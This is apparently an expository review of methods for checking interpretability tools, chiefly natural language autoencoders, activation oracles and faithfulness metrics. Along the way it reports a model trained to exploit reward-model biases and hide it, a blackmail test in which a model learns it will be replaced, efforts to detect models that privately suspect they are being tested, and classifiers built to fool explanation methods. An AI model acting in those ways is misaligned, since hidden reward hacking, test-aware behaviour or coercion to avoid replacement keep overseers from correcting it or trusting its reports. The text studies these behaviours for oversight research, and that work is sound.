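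Two untrained copies can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. The team therefore began with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude guessed from the text alone what another model would be processing, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

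The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of one activation and the reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each. A description received a higher reward the closer its rebuilt activation was to the original, and training made descriptions like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reconstructor was trained at the same time on the same pairs of descriptions and activations. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

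### What the reward leaves out

The reward compares two lists of numbers, so it would be just as high if the verbaliser wrote in a private code that only the reconstructor could read. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the style learned there keep the text readable, but they don't ensure that it is true.

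*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successful rebuilding shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can also identify its target. In Grandy's example, people could tell which guest Paul meant by "the man with a martini", although the glass held water. A verbaliser might describe an activation from an undated contract as "a lease signed in Lyon in 1987". If the reconstructor has learned to associate such phrases with contracts, the invented place and date don't harm the reconstruction and may improve it.

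Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their reward did not guarantee true descriptions, so they ran several checks. They began with five kinds of text where they could tell in advance what an activation was likely to contain. Descriptions revealed more of this information as training went on, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given only the text would probably do well on all five tasks, as the researchers say, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing one NLA with another.

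To look for a private code, they changed the wording of descriptions without changing the meaning, and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French all made little difference. Translation into French would have destroyed a code hidden in the choice of words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found little effect when another model reworded the descriptions from one publicly released NLA. These results are good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text, but they don't show that the text is true, because the reconstructor could also use the ordinary meaning of a false sentence.

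### Editing a description to change what the model does

In another check, the researchers edited a description and used the result to intervene on the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and had the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each version. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction $\Delta$, and changed the model's activation at the line break from $h$ to

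$$h + \alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

Adding the word "mouse" to the description may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference between the two rebuilt activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not named an odd number. They concluded that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward. They also report that the model's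 tendency to give even numbers in this test depends on small details of the setup and did not appear in the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the difference simply carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers lose points. This is a good objection because the experiment mostly tests the reconstructor, showing that it can turn a change in meaning into a change in an activation that affects behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish whether the verbaliser read the original activation correctly, since an inaccurate description might have produced much the same direction after the same edit.

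A more convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that the training data included prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, and they searched and found such data. Their prediction concerned something outside the model and could easily have been wrong. But this is one success, and a reader of the paper can't tell how many other suggestions failed to produce a finding.

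### Naming a fictional study

The team also tried NLAs in an auditing game, using a version of the reward-seeking model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had built. That model had been trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

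Investigators with an NLA could do this without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. NLAs did not help investigators find significantly more of the individual preferences. When investigators could search the documents the model had first learned from, they usually found the study within a few queries, and the NLA added nothing.

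### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. The results may be misleading if a model detects the test and behaves better than usual. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to have it replaced and was having an affair. The model decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

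Nobody can look up whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers used much the same approach as Cronbach and Meehl did for anxiety. They changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether their measurement changed too. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random places in the model's replies. They counted the conversation as "aware" if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

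They tried three kinds of change.

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 tests with ordinary conversations. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions. In ten of the 16 tests it flagged more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected anything.
- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the direction to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
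- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect suspicion the model does not express. Šekrst and Geld reply that something in the model clearly responds to the difference between tests and real use, but it might represent artificial-looking prompts or exam formatting rather than suspicion. Such a representation would have responded to the same changes in the same way.

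Their objection applies most directly to the realism experiment, because the rewriting removed the exam formatting. It applies less to steering, which left the prompts unchanged, but the direction added there might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present conversation. Both coding sessions that the measure flagged were about designing tests, which suggests that the topic alone can trigger it. A stricter check would separate belief from format by comparing two cases: a realistic request that the model has been told is a test, and an exam question that a real student has pasted into a chat.

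In the blackmail test, the model often said that it suspected a test, which gave some independent evidence to check the NLA measure against. The measure came out lower than the rate at which the model said this. This was partly because the measure sampled only 50 places in a long reply, but even descriptions of the words right next to the model's remark didn't mention a test. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare tests, not as the probability that a model suspects something. That is sensible, but even a comparison is reliable only if the measure misses about as much on one test as on another.

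### False details in useful descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are plainly false claims about the input text that anyone with the text can catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but included a false claim that the text cited a particular chronicle. Like this one, most of the false claims were related to the text.

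True claims were also more likely to recur when the researchers described activations from neighbouring tokens. They therefore read descriptions for themes and for claims that come up repeatedly. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but repetition is not independent confirmation, because the descriptions come from the same verbaliser and the activations come from nearly the same text.

The reconstructor is an unreliable check on whether a claim is true, because false claims can also help it rebuild the activation. The researchers tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the results varied a lot from text to text. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. In the invented example, "signed in Lyon" is false but still indicates that the text is a contract.

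Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could pick the right description of an activation over a wrong one. It picked the right one in all 320 comparisons when the wrong one came from another conversation, but only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points) when the wrong one was a copy of the right one with a single claim made false. The second result is not clearly better than chance. The verbaliser wrote the "right" descriptions, so some may have contained other errors, which would make the comparison less reliable. But the result fits how NLAs are trained, because the reward never compares a true description with a slightly false one.

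In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common false or unsupported claims are in the descriptions produced by four publicly released NLAs. A language model compared each description with the source text and classified between 76% and 93% of the claims about the text as unsupported or contradicted.

The same descriptions were still informative. The researchers gave them to a language model that could not see the text and asked it multiple-choice questions about things like topic, tense and sentiment. It answered 79% to 86% of them correctly. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

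One of their examples shows how both results can hold. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, and later as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but a reader can still tell from the description that the text is about to give somebody's real name, which is enough to predict what comes next.

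Knowing the topic would be enough to answer many of these questions, so the researchers also used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers. An invented example is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question of who lent the book. They compared the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer after reading the right description with the probability it assigned after reading the other text's description. At the warm start, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other description did. A few hundred training steps later, this had risen to between three and eleven times. Training had therefore added specific information as well as themes, even though most of the individual claims lacked support.

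### Does training make descriptions less truthful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as rebuilding improved. The two results are hard to compare because the teams used different models, judges and sources for the warm-start summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also counted only verifiably false claims about the text, while Lek and colleagues counted every claim the text did not support, which would include details that the text left open but did not contradict.

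Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of this index is the number of writing defects. Both teams agree that the writing gets worse. The share of unsupported claims also rose when measured separately, so poor writing is not the whole explanation. Lek and colleagues also cite Michael Zhang and Alex Turner's finding that claims became less plausible during normal NLA training. Both results may be right for the models studied. If the reconstructor were good at penalising false claims, we would expect fewer of them, but neither team found a decrease.

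### Claims about the text and claims about the model

Checking a description against the input text does not show whether the description is true of the activation. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, about what an activation contains, and about how the model processes the input, such as what it plans. A reader can check only the first kind against the input text.

A claim in a description can be true of the text but false of the activation. If a contract names its tenant on page one, a description of an activation on page nine may give the correct name even though the model no longer represents it there. The reverse also happens. In the conversation that ended in Russian, nothing in the user's early words supported the description's claim that the user was Russian, so a judge comparing the description with the text would have marked it as unsupported. But the claim apparently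 described accurately what the model had wrongly inferred, and it led the researchers to the faulty data.

Lek and colleagues had their judge leave out claims about future text and hidden computation, because these cannot be checked against the source text. Their range of 76% to 93% therefore excludes claims like "the model plans to rhyme with rabbit". People most want to use NLAs for claims of this kind, but no study has measured how often such claims are false. A high error rate on checkable claims is a reason to doubt the uncheckable ones, but it is not an estimate of how often those are wrong.

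### What rebuilding cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the reward that would remain even if the reconstructor were perfect. NLAs rescale every activation to length 1. The squared distance between an activation $h$ and a guess $u$ of the same length is

$$\|h-u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,h\cdot u$$

Many activations may fit the same description. If their average is $\mu$, the average error of a guess is $2 - 2\,\mu\cdot u$. The best guess points in the same direction as $\mu$, which makes the error

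$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

The reward therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Adding a detail that rules out some of these activations without changing their average does not increase the reward.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. With no description, the best guess is the average, $(0,0)$, which gives a squared error of 1. A description that correctly says the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain are opposites, so the best guess is still $(0,0)$ and the error is still 1. Guessing $(1,0)$ would be worse, because the error would be 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The description is therefore true and informative but does not reduce the best achievable error.

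Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is $(1,0)$ and the noise has moved it to $(0.55, 0.5)$, about as close to $(0,1)$ as to $(1,0)$. With a moderate amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.6 in each number), the best estimate without a description is a compromise, roughly $(0.48, 0.41)$. If the description rules out the vertical directions, the best estimate is about $(0.91, 0)$. The squared error falls from 0.44 to 0.01, so the description earns a reward.

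If there is hardly any noise, the reconstructor can read off the activation and doesn't need the description. If there is almost nothing but noise, only the average matters and the original problem returns. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models. Each cell below gives the figure for the ordinary NLA first, then the figure for Flow-NLA.

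| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7%, 71.9% | 79.7%, 80.3% | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8%, 60.8% | 84.2%, 83.8% | 1.38, 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3%, 72.8% | 77.5%, 78.4% | 1.50, 0.75 |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims still lacked support. They were slightly worse for predicting whether two of the three models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for the third. It is unclear why the new reward helps. The blind spot explains how a true detail can go unrewarded, but not why training adds false ones. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the two setups may also have contributed. The new reward does not compare the description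 with the source text, so it can still favour a false detail that helps to remove the noise.

### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

A description can also be true for the wrong reason, because the language model that writes it can draw on its own knowledge. If it infers from an activation that the text mentioned Japan, it can add that the currency is the yen, whether or not the target model had represented the yen.

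Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this in two older methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as activation oracle training does, while Patchscopes uses a model without this training. The researchers first gave an ordinary copy of the model questions from an existing benchmark, such as which currency a country uses, along with the original text but no activations. For the Llama model they used, the ordinary copy averaged 64% correct, the same as LIT, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not show that a method has revealed anything about the target beyond the text the target was reading.

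The researchers then invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and taught these facts only to the target. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When the describing model was given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, it was better at naming the original, stereotypical attributes than the ones the target had learned. When both the people and the attributes were made up, neither method got any answers right.

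Finally, they reversed the arrangement and taught the made-up facts to the describing model instead of the target. A faithful method should then have found nothing, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so chance may explain the lowest scores but is unlikely to explain the highest.

Activation oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled facts, oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, up from 5% without the training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. In the secret-word test, all four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested also beat the one in twenty expected without activations. These results show that oracles get some information from the target, but a reader can't tell whether an individual answer came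 from there.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but their results suggest another reading of the auditing game. The verbaliser in that game began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have been drawing on its own training and not on the activation. That would still have helped the auditor, because the original model had learned about the study too. But the description would be weaker evidence that the model was using this knowledge when it put chocolate in the recipe. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer of the same model, its descriptions named particular biases but did not mention reward models, which is evidence against the idea that the verbaliser mentions the study whatever activation it receives.

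## Judging an explanation by whether it predicts what the model does

A researcher can find out that an explanation of a model's behaviour is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, nobody can look up whether a model was drawing on what it had learned about the fictional Oxford study when it put chocolate in a recipe, but a researcher can change the request and see whether the chocolate disappears. If an explanation implies that it will and it doesn't, the explanation is wrong in at least that respect. The hard part is choosing which predictions to test, because an explanation can pass one set and fail another.

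### Deleting what an explanation ranks as important

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and an explanation ranks the applicant's details by importance, with income first and existing debt second. In a deletion test, researchers replace the top-ranked details with neutral values and measure how far the model's score for refusal falls. A large fall supports the ranking. An insertion test starts with every detail set to a neutral value and restores the top-ranked ones first. If the ranking is good, the score should rise quickly. Some versions of these tests change the details by small random amounts instead of replacing them.

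The weakness of this method is that the altered inputs can be unrealistic. Replacing a retired applicant's age with the average can produce a 40-year-old who has worked for 45 years. The model never saw such a record in training, so its score may change for reasons unrelated to how it treats real applicants. Networks trained on the FunnyBirds images avoid this problem because those images include birds with missing parts, but few models in use are trained this way.

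The tests can also favour particular explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to altered inputs, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a test favours LIME if it alters inputs in the same way. When a test scores explanations by how well they match the model's outputs on a set of altered inputs, the explanation fitted directly to that set scores best. One way of altering the inputs gives LIME, another gives SHAP, and making the changes ever smaller gives the plain gradient. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the tester chose to alter the inputs.

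A dishonest developer can exploit a test that relies on altered records. Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people by race or gender but switched to a harmless decoy input when given the kind of altered record that LIME or SHAP produces. LIME or SHAP then named the decoy, so the explanation may pass such a test.

### Testing an explanation on unaltered data

Rawal and colleagues set three requirements for a better measure. The best explanation should be able to differ between cases ("local contextualization") and between models ("model relativism"). The score for an explanation of real cases should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones ("on-manifold evaluation").

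A fixed answer key can fail the first two. For a model that adds 0.7 times one input to 0.3 times another, researchers often use the weights as the correct explanation of every case. Measures that compare only ranks and signs then give a perfect score to any explanation that gives both inputs positive scores and ranks the first one higher. That explanation would also get a perfect score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second input hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

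The measure they propose, AXE, uses only real cases. To score an explanation of one case, it keeps the $n$ inputs that the explanation ranks highest, ignores the rest, and finds the $k$ cases in the data that are most similar on those inputs. It then uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the original case. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the guess for case $x_i$ and $m(x_i)$ is the model's actual prediction, the overall score for $\nu$ cases is the share of correct guesses,

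$$\mathrm{AXE} = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\right]$$

In their example, the data form four clusters around the points $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and the model predicts 1 whenever the first input is positive. For the case $(2,2)$, one explanation ranks the first input higher. Its nearest neighbours on that input come from the clusters at $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$, where the model always predicts 1, so the guess is correct and the score is about 1. Another explanation ranks the second input higher. The nearest neighbours on that input come from $(2,2)$ and $(-2,2)$, where the model predicts 1 for only half the cases, so the score is about 0.5, no better than chance.

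A test that makes small random changes can't distinguish these explanations, because moving either input slightly away from 2 leaves the prediction at 1, so both explanations score zero. Changes large enough to push the first input below zero distinguish them, but many of the altered points then lie between the clusters, where there are no real cases.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on Slack's deceptive models and compared it with two other measures, PGI and PGU. An explanation scores well on PGI if changing the inputs it ranks as important has a large effect, and well on PGU if changing the other inputs has a small effect. In ten comparisons across three datasets on credit and crime, AXE always scored the explanation that named race or gender above those that named a decoy. PGI failed to do so three times and PGU seven times. The researchers could count these failures because they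 knew what the models used, so this was also a test with a planted answer.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the measure to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. An explanation would be especially useful here because it could show that one of two equally accurate models relies on gender.

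AXE is a good check against Slack's trick, but it works poorly when several inputs carry the same information, because it uses only the model's predictions on the data. If two models agree on every case, any given explanation gets the same score for both. Suppose income and savings always rise together in a bank's records, and one model uses only income while another uses only savings. AXE would give full credit to an explanation that named savings for the income model. Changing income while holding savings fixed would reveal the difference, but it would also create the kind of unrealistic applicant that the third requirement rules out. AXE also ignores whether an input counted for or against the applicant.

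### When measures of faithfulness disagree

The choice of test can determine which explanation ranks highest. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a small model with four yes-or-no inputs. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and removing one lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compared three explanations, each a list of importance scores, using three common definitions of faithfulness.

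| Importance scores | Two top-ranked inputs | Error in predicting the effect of removing one input (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

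Each explanation does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but it comes last on the other two measures because the inputs interact. The first input matters a great deal when the other three are present, but the first and second alone give a score of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation such as "income was important" is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depended on income, that income alone would have been enough for it, or that changing income would have moved the score by a certain amount. Each of the three measures tests one of these claims, so none of them is wrong. Anyone choosing a measure therefore has to decide which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

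They suggest justifying these decisions by the form of the explanation, the rules it has to satisfy and the purpose it serves. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, which gives the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant and dividing the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history and debt. The law supports choosing a reference applicant who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why this person was refused rather than approved, and should show what to improve.

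It is harder to settle how to divide a joint effect. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Nair's method assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

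Shanklin and colleagues analyse only tests based on the model's outputs, so their work does not help researchers choose between those tests and tests of internal mechanisms. It does show that a faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report which claim they tested. The colleague who reads the label "detects legal text" likewise has to decide what it means before he can test it.

### Predicting when a feature is active

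Researchers usually test feature labels by prediction too. One language model writes the label, and a second uses it to predict which new passages activate the feature. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes two versions of the test. In "detection", the second model judges whole passages, and in "fuzzing" it judges particular words or parts of words within them.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages for each feature. Two are the passages that activate the feature most, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activity, and ten come at random from the rest. The score is the accuracy of the second model's predictions. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a model that answered "inactive" every time would score 10 out of 14, or 71%, without reading the label.

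Random passages are also easy to tell apart from contracts. A reader given the label "detects legal text" would pick out the contracts, but a reader given "detects long formal sentences" would too. To choose between the labels, the test needs passages for which they give different predictions, such as a recipe written in long formal sentences and a chatty message about a parking fine. A high score on random passages rules out labels that are badly wrong, but not those that are nearly right.

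A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may be poor or the feature may respond to so many unrelated things that no short label would fit. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to separate these possibilities in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). They tested, without using a label, whether the passages that activate a feature have something recognisable in common. In "intruder detection", a person or a language model looks for the passage that does not belong with the others. In a faster method, a small model converts passages into lists of numbers, and the researchers check whether passages that activate the feature are more alike than those that do not.

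On 56 features, people's success at finding intruders correlated at 0.84 with the language model's success and at 0.48 with the faster method's scores. The language model's success also correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and at 0.59 with detection scores, so features with recognisable examples tend to get labels that predict well. The passages on which a feature was most active were also the easiest to recognise, so a label based only on them may describe the feature's weaker activity badly.

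Intruder detection can show that a feature is worth labelling, but not whether the label is correct. A reader could spot a poem among four contracts without knowing whether the feature responds to the contracts' subject or their style.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The equivalent test for a model's answers is whether an explanation helps someone predict the answer to an altered question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test as counterfactual simulatability. If a hiring system rejects an applicant and gives lack of senior experience as the reason, a reader would expect adding ten years as a director to change the outcome, and deleting "women's" from "women's chess club" to make no difference. If deleting the word changes the outcome and adding the experience doesn't, the stated reason was not a good guide to what the system does.

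Later researchers mostly tested this by planting a hint in a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and then removing it. This gives a clear result, but only for one kind of cause, which the researchers chose themselves. To find causes that nobody had chosen, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 of a model's answers to each of many real users' prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate step checks whether the experiments support the resulting explanation.

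In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma got the upper limit wrong in 26 of 30 answers, usually giving it as 9. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, leaving the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

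Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong 57% of the time with the names `upper` and `lower`, and 20% with `range` and `offset`. Replacing only one of the original names removed most of the mistakes. Removing the surrounding code had little effect, which is evidence against that code being the cause. With a comment explaining what the two parameters did, Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time. It apparently relied on what names like "max" and "min" suggest, even when its step-by-step account of the arithmetic was correct.

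CHIVE also refuted an explanation that a model gave in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in four of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues use only measured results as correct answers, not CHIVE's written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. For example, renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points,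 so a claim about that edit would count as true. They discard edits with effects in between, because chance variation among 30 answers could change the result.

The false claims are hard to dismiss because each comes from an idea the investigator thought worth testing. A language model that doesn't know the result writes the description of each edit, so the wording can't reveal the result. The researchers removed claims about vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. Restoring the rest did not change the main findings.

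### Whether tools that read activations improve the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders help with such predictions. A language model received the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It made one estimate from the conversation alone and another when it could use one of the tools up to five times. It could not run the edit or alter the model's activations, since either would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

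The table shows the results for Gemma. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
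| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers also tried more tool calls, a second target model and a model that reasons before answering, and they had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings. None of these changes improved the scores.

The predictors did use the tools. In one case, a user had pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly described part of it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisations. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to make the same mistake if it saw that part alone. Without a tool, it gave a probability of 0.25. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never mentioned recovered code, so the predictor raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did make the same mistake.

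In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default stopped the behaviour.

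Tool outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA descriptions the predictor had read for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions at every position in the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation. With the NLA, the predictor more often decided that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

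In auditing games, the tools could reveal a concept that was missing from the conversation. In this experiment, the cause was already in the conversation, so finding it in an activation added little. Karvonen and colleagues consider several possible reasons why the tools missed the causal link. Activations may not contain it, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits. It may be there but lost in the tools' output, or the predictors may not have used the tools well. The experiment doesn't show which of these explains the failure. It also doesn't show how high a score was achievable, since some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

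### Why test something anyone could look up?

Nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of renaming two parameters, because running the edit takes a moment. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that any test of this kind must have the same limitation. Tools matter most where no other method can check their answers, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. But researchers can't score a tool on questions without known answers. They can instead use checkable questions of the same form, in which a model does something unusual and the tool has to help explain why. If a tool fails on these, people have less reason to trust it on questions they can't check.

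This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many of their cases depend on how the model represents its input, such as how it reads an ambiguous sentence, which these tools are meant to reveal. But a hidden suspicion might leave a clear sign in the activations even if the influence of a parameter's name does not. Failure on CHIVE is therefore stronger evidence against using the tools to find causes in a prompt than against using them to detect suspicion.

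Another defence of the tools is that people can use them to find ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four successes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported for NLAs, including the conversation that ended in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts.

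This weakens the claim that the NLA was needed to find the cause. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, and may have unintentionally included the details that mattered. Someone also still has to work out which guess in the list is right, and an NLA might help with that even though it didn't help on CHIVE.

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE records what happened after each edit, so its results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, their own conversations and asked whether a given edit would change the models' behaviour. The researchers trained each model on about 40,000 such questions with known answers.

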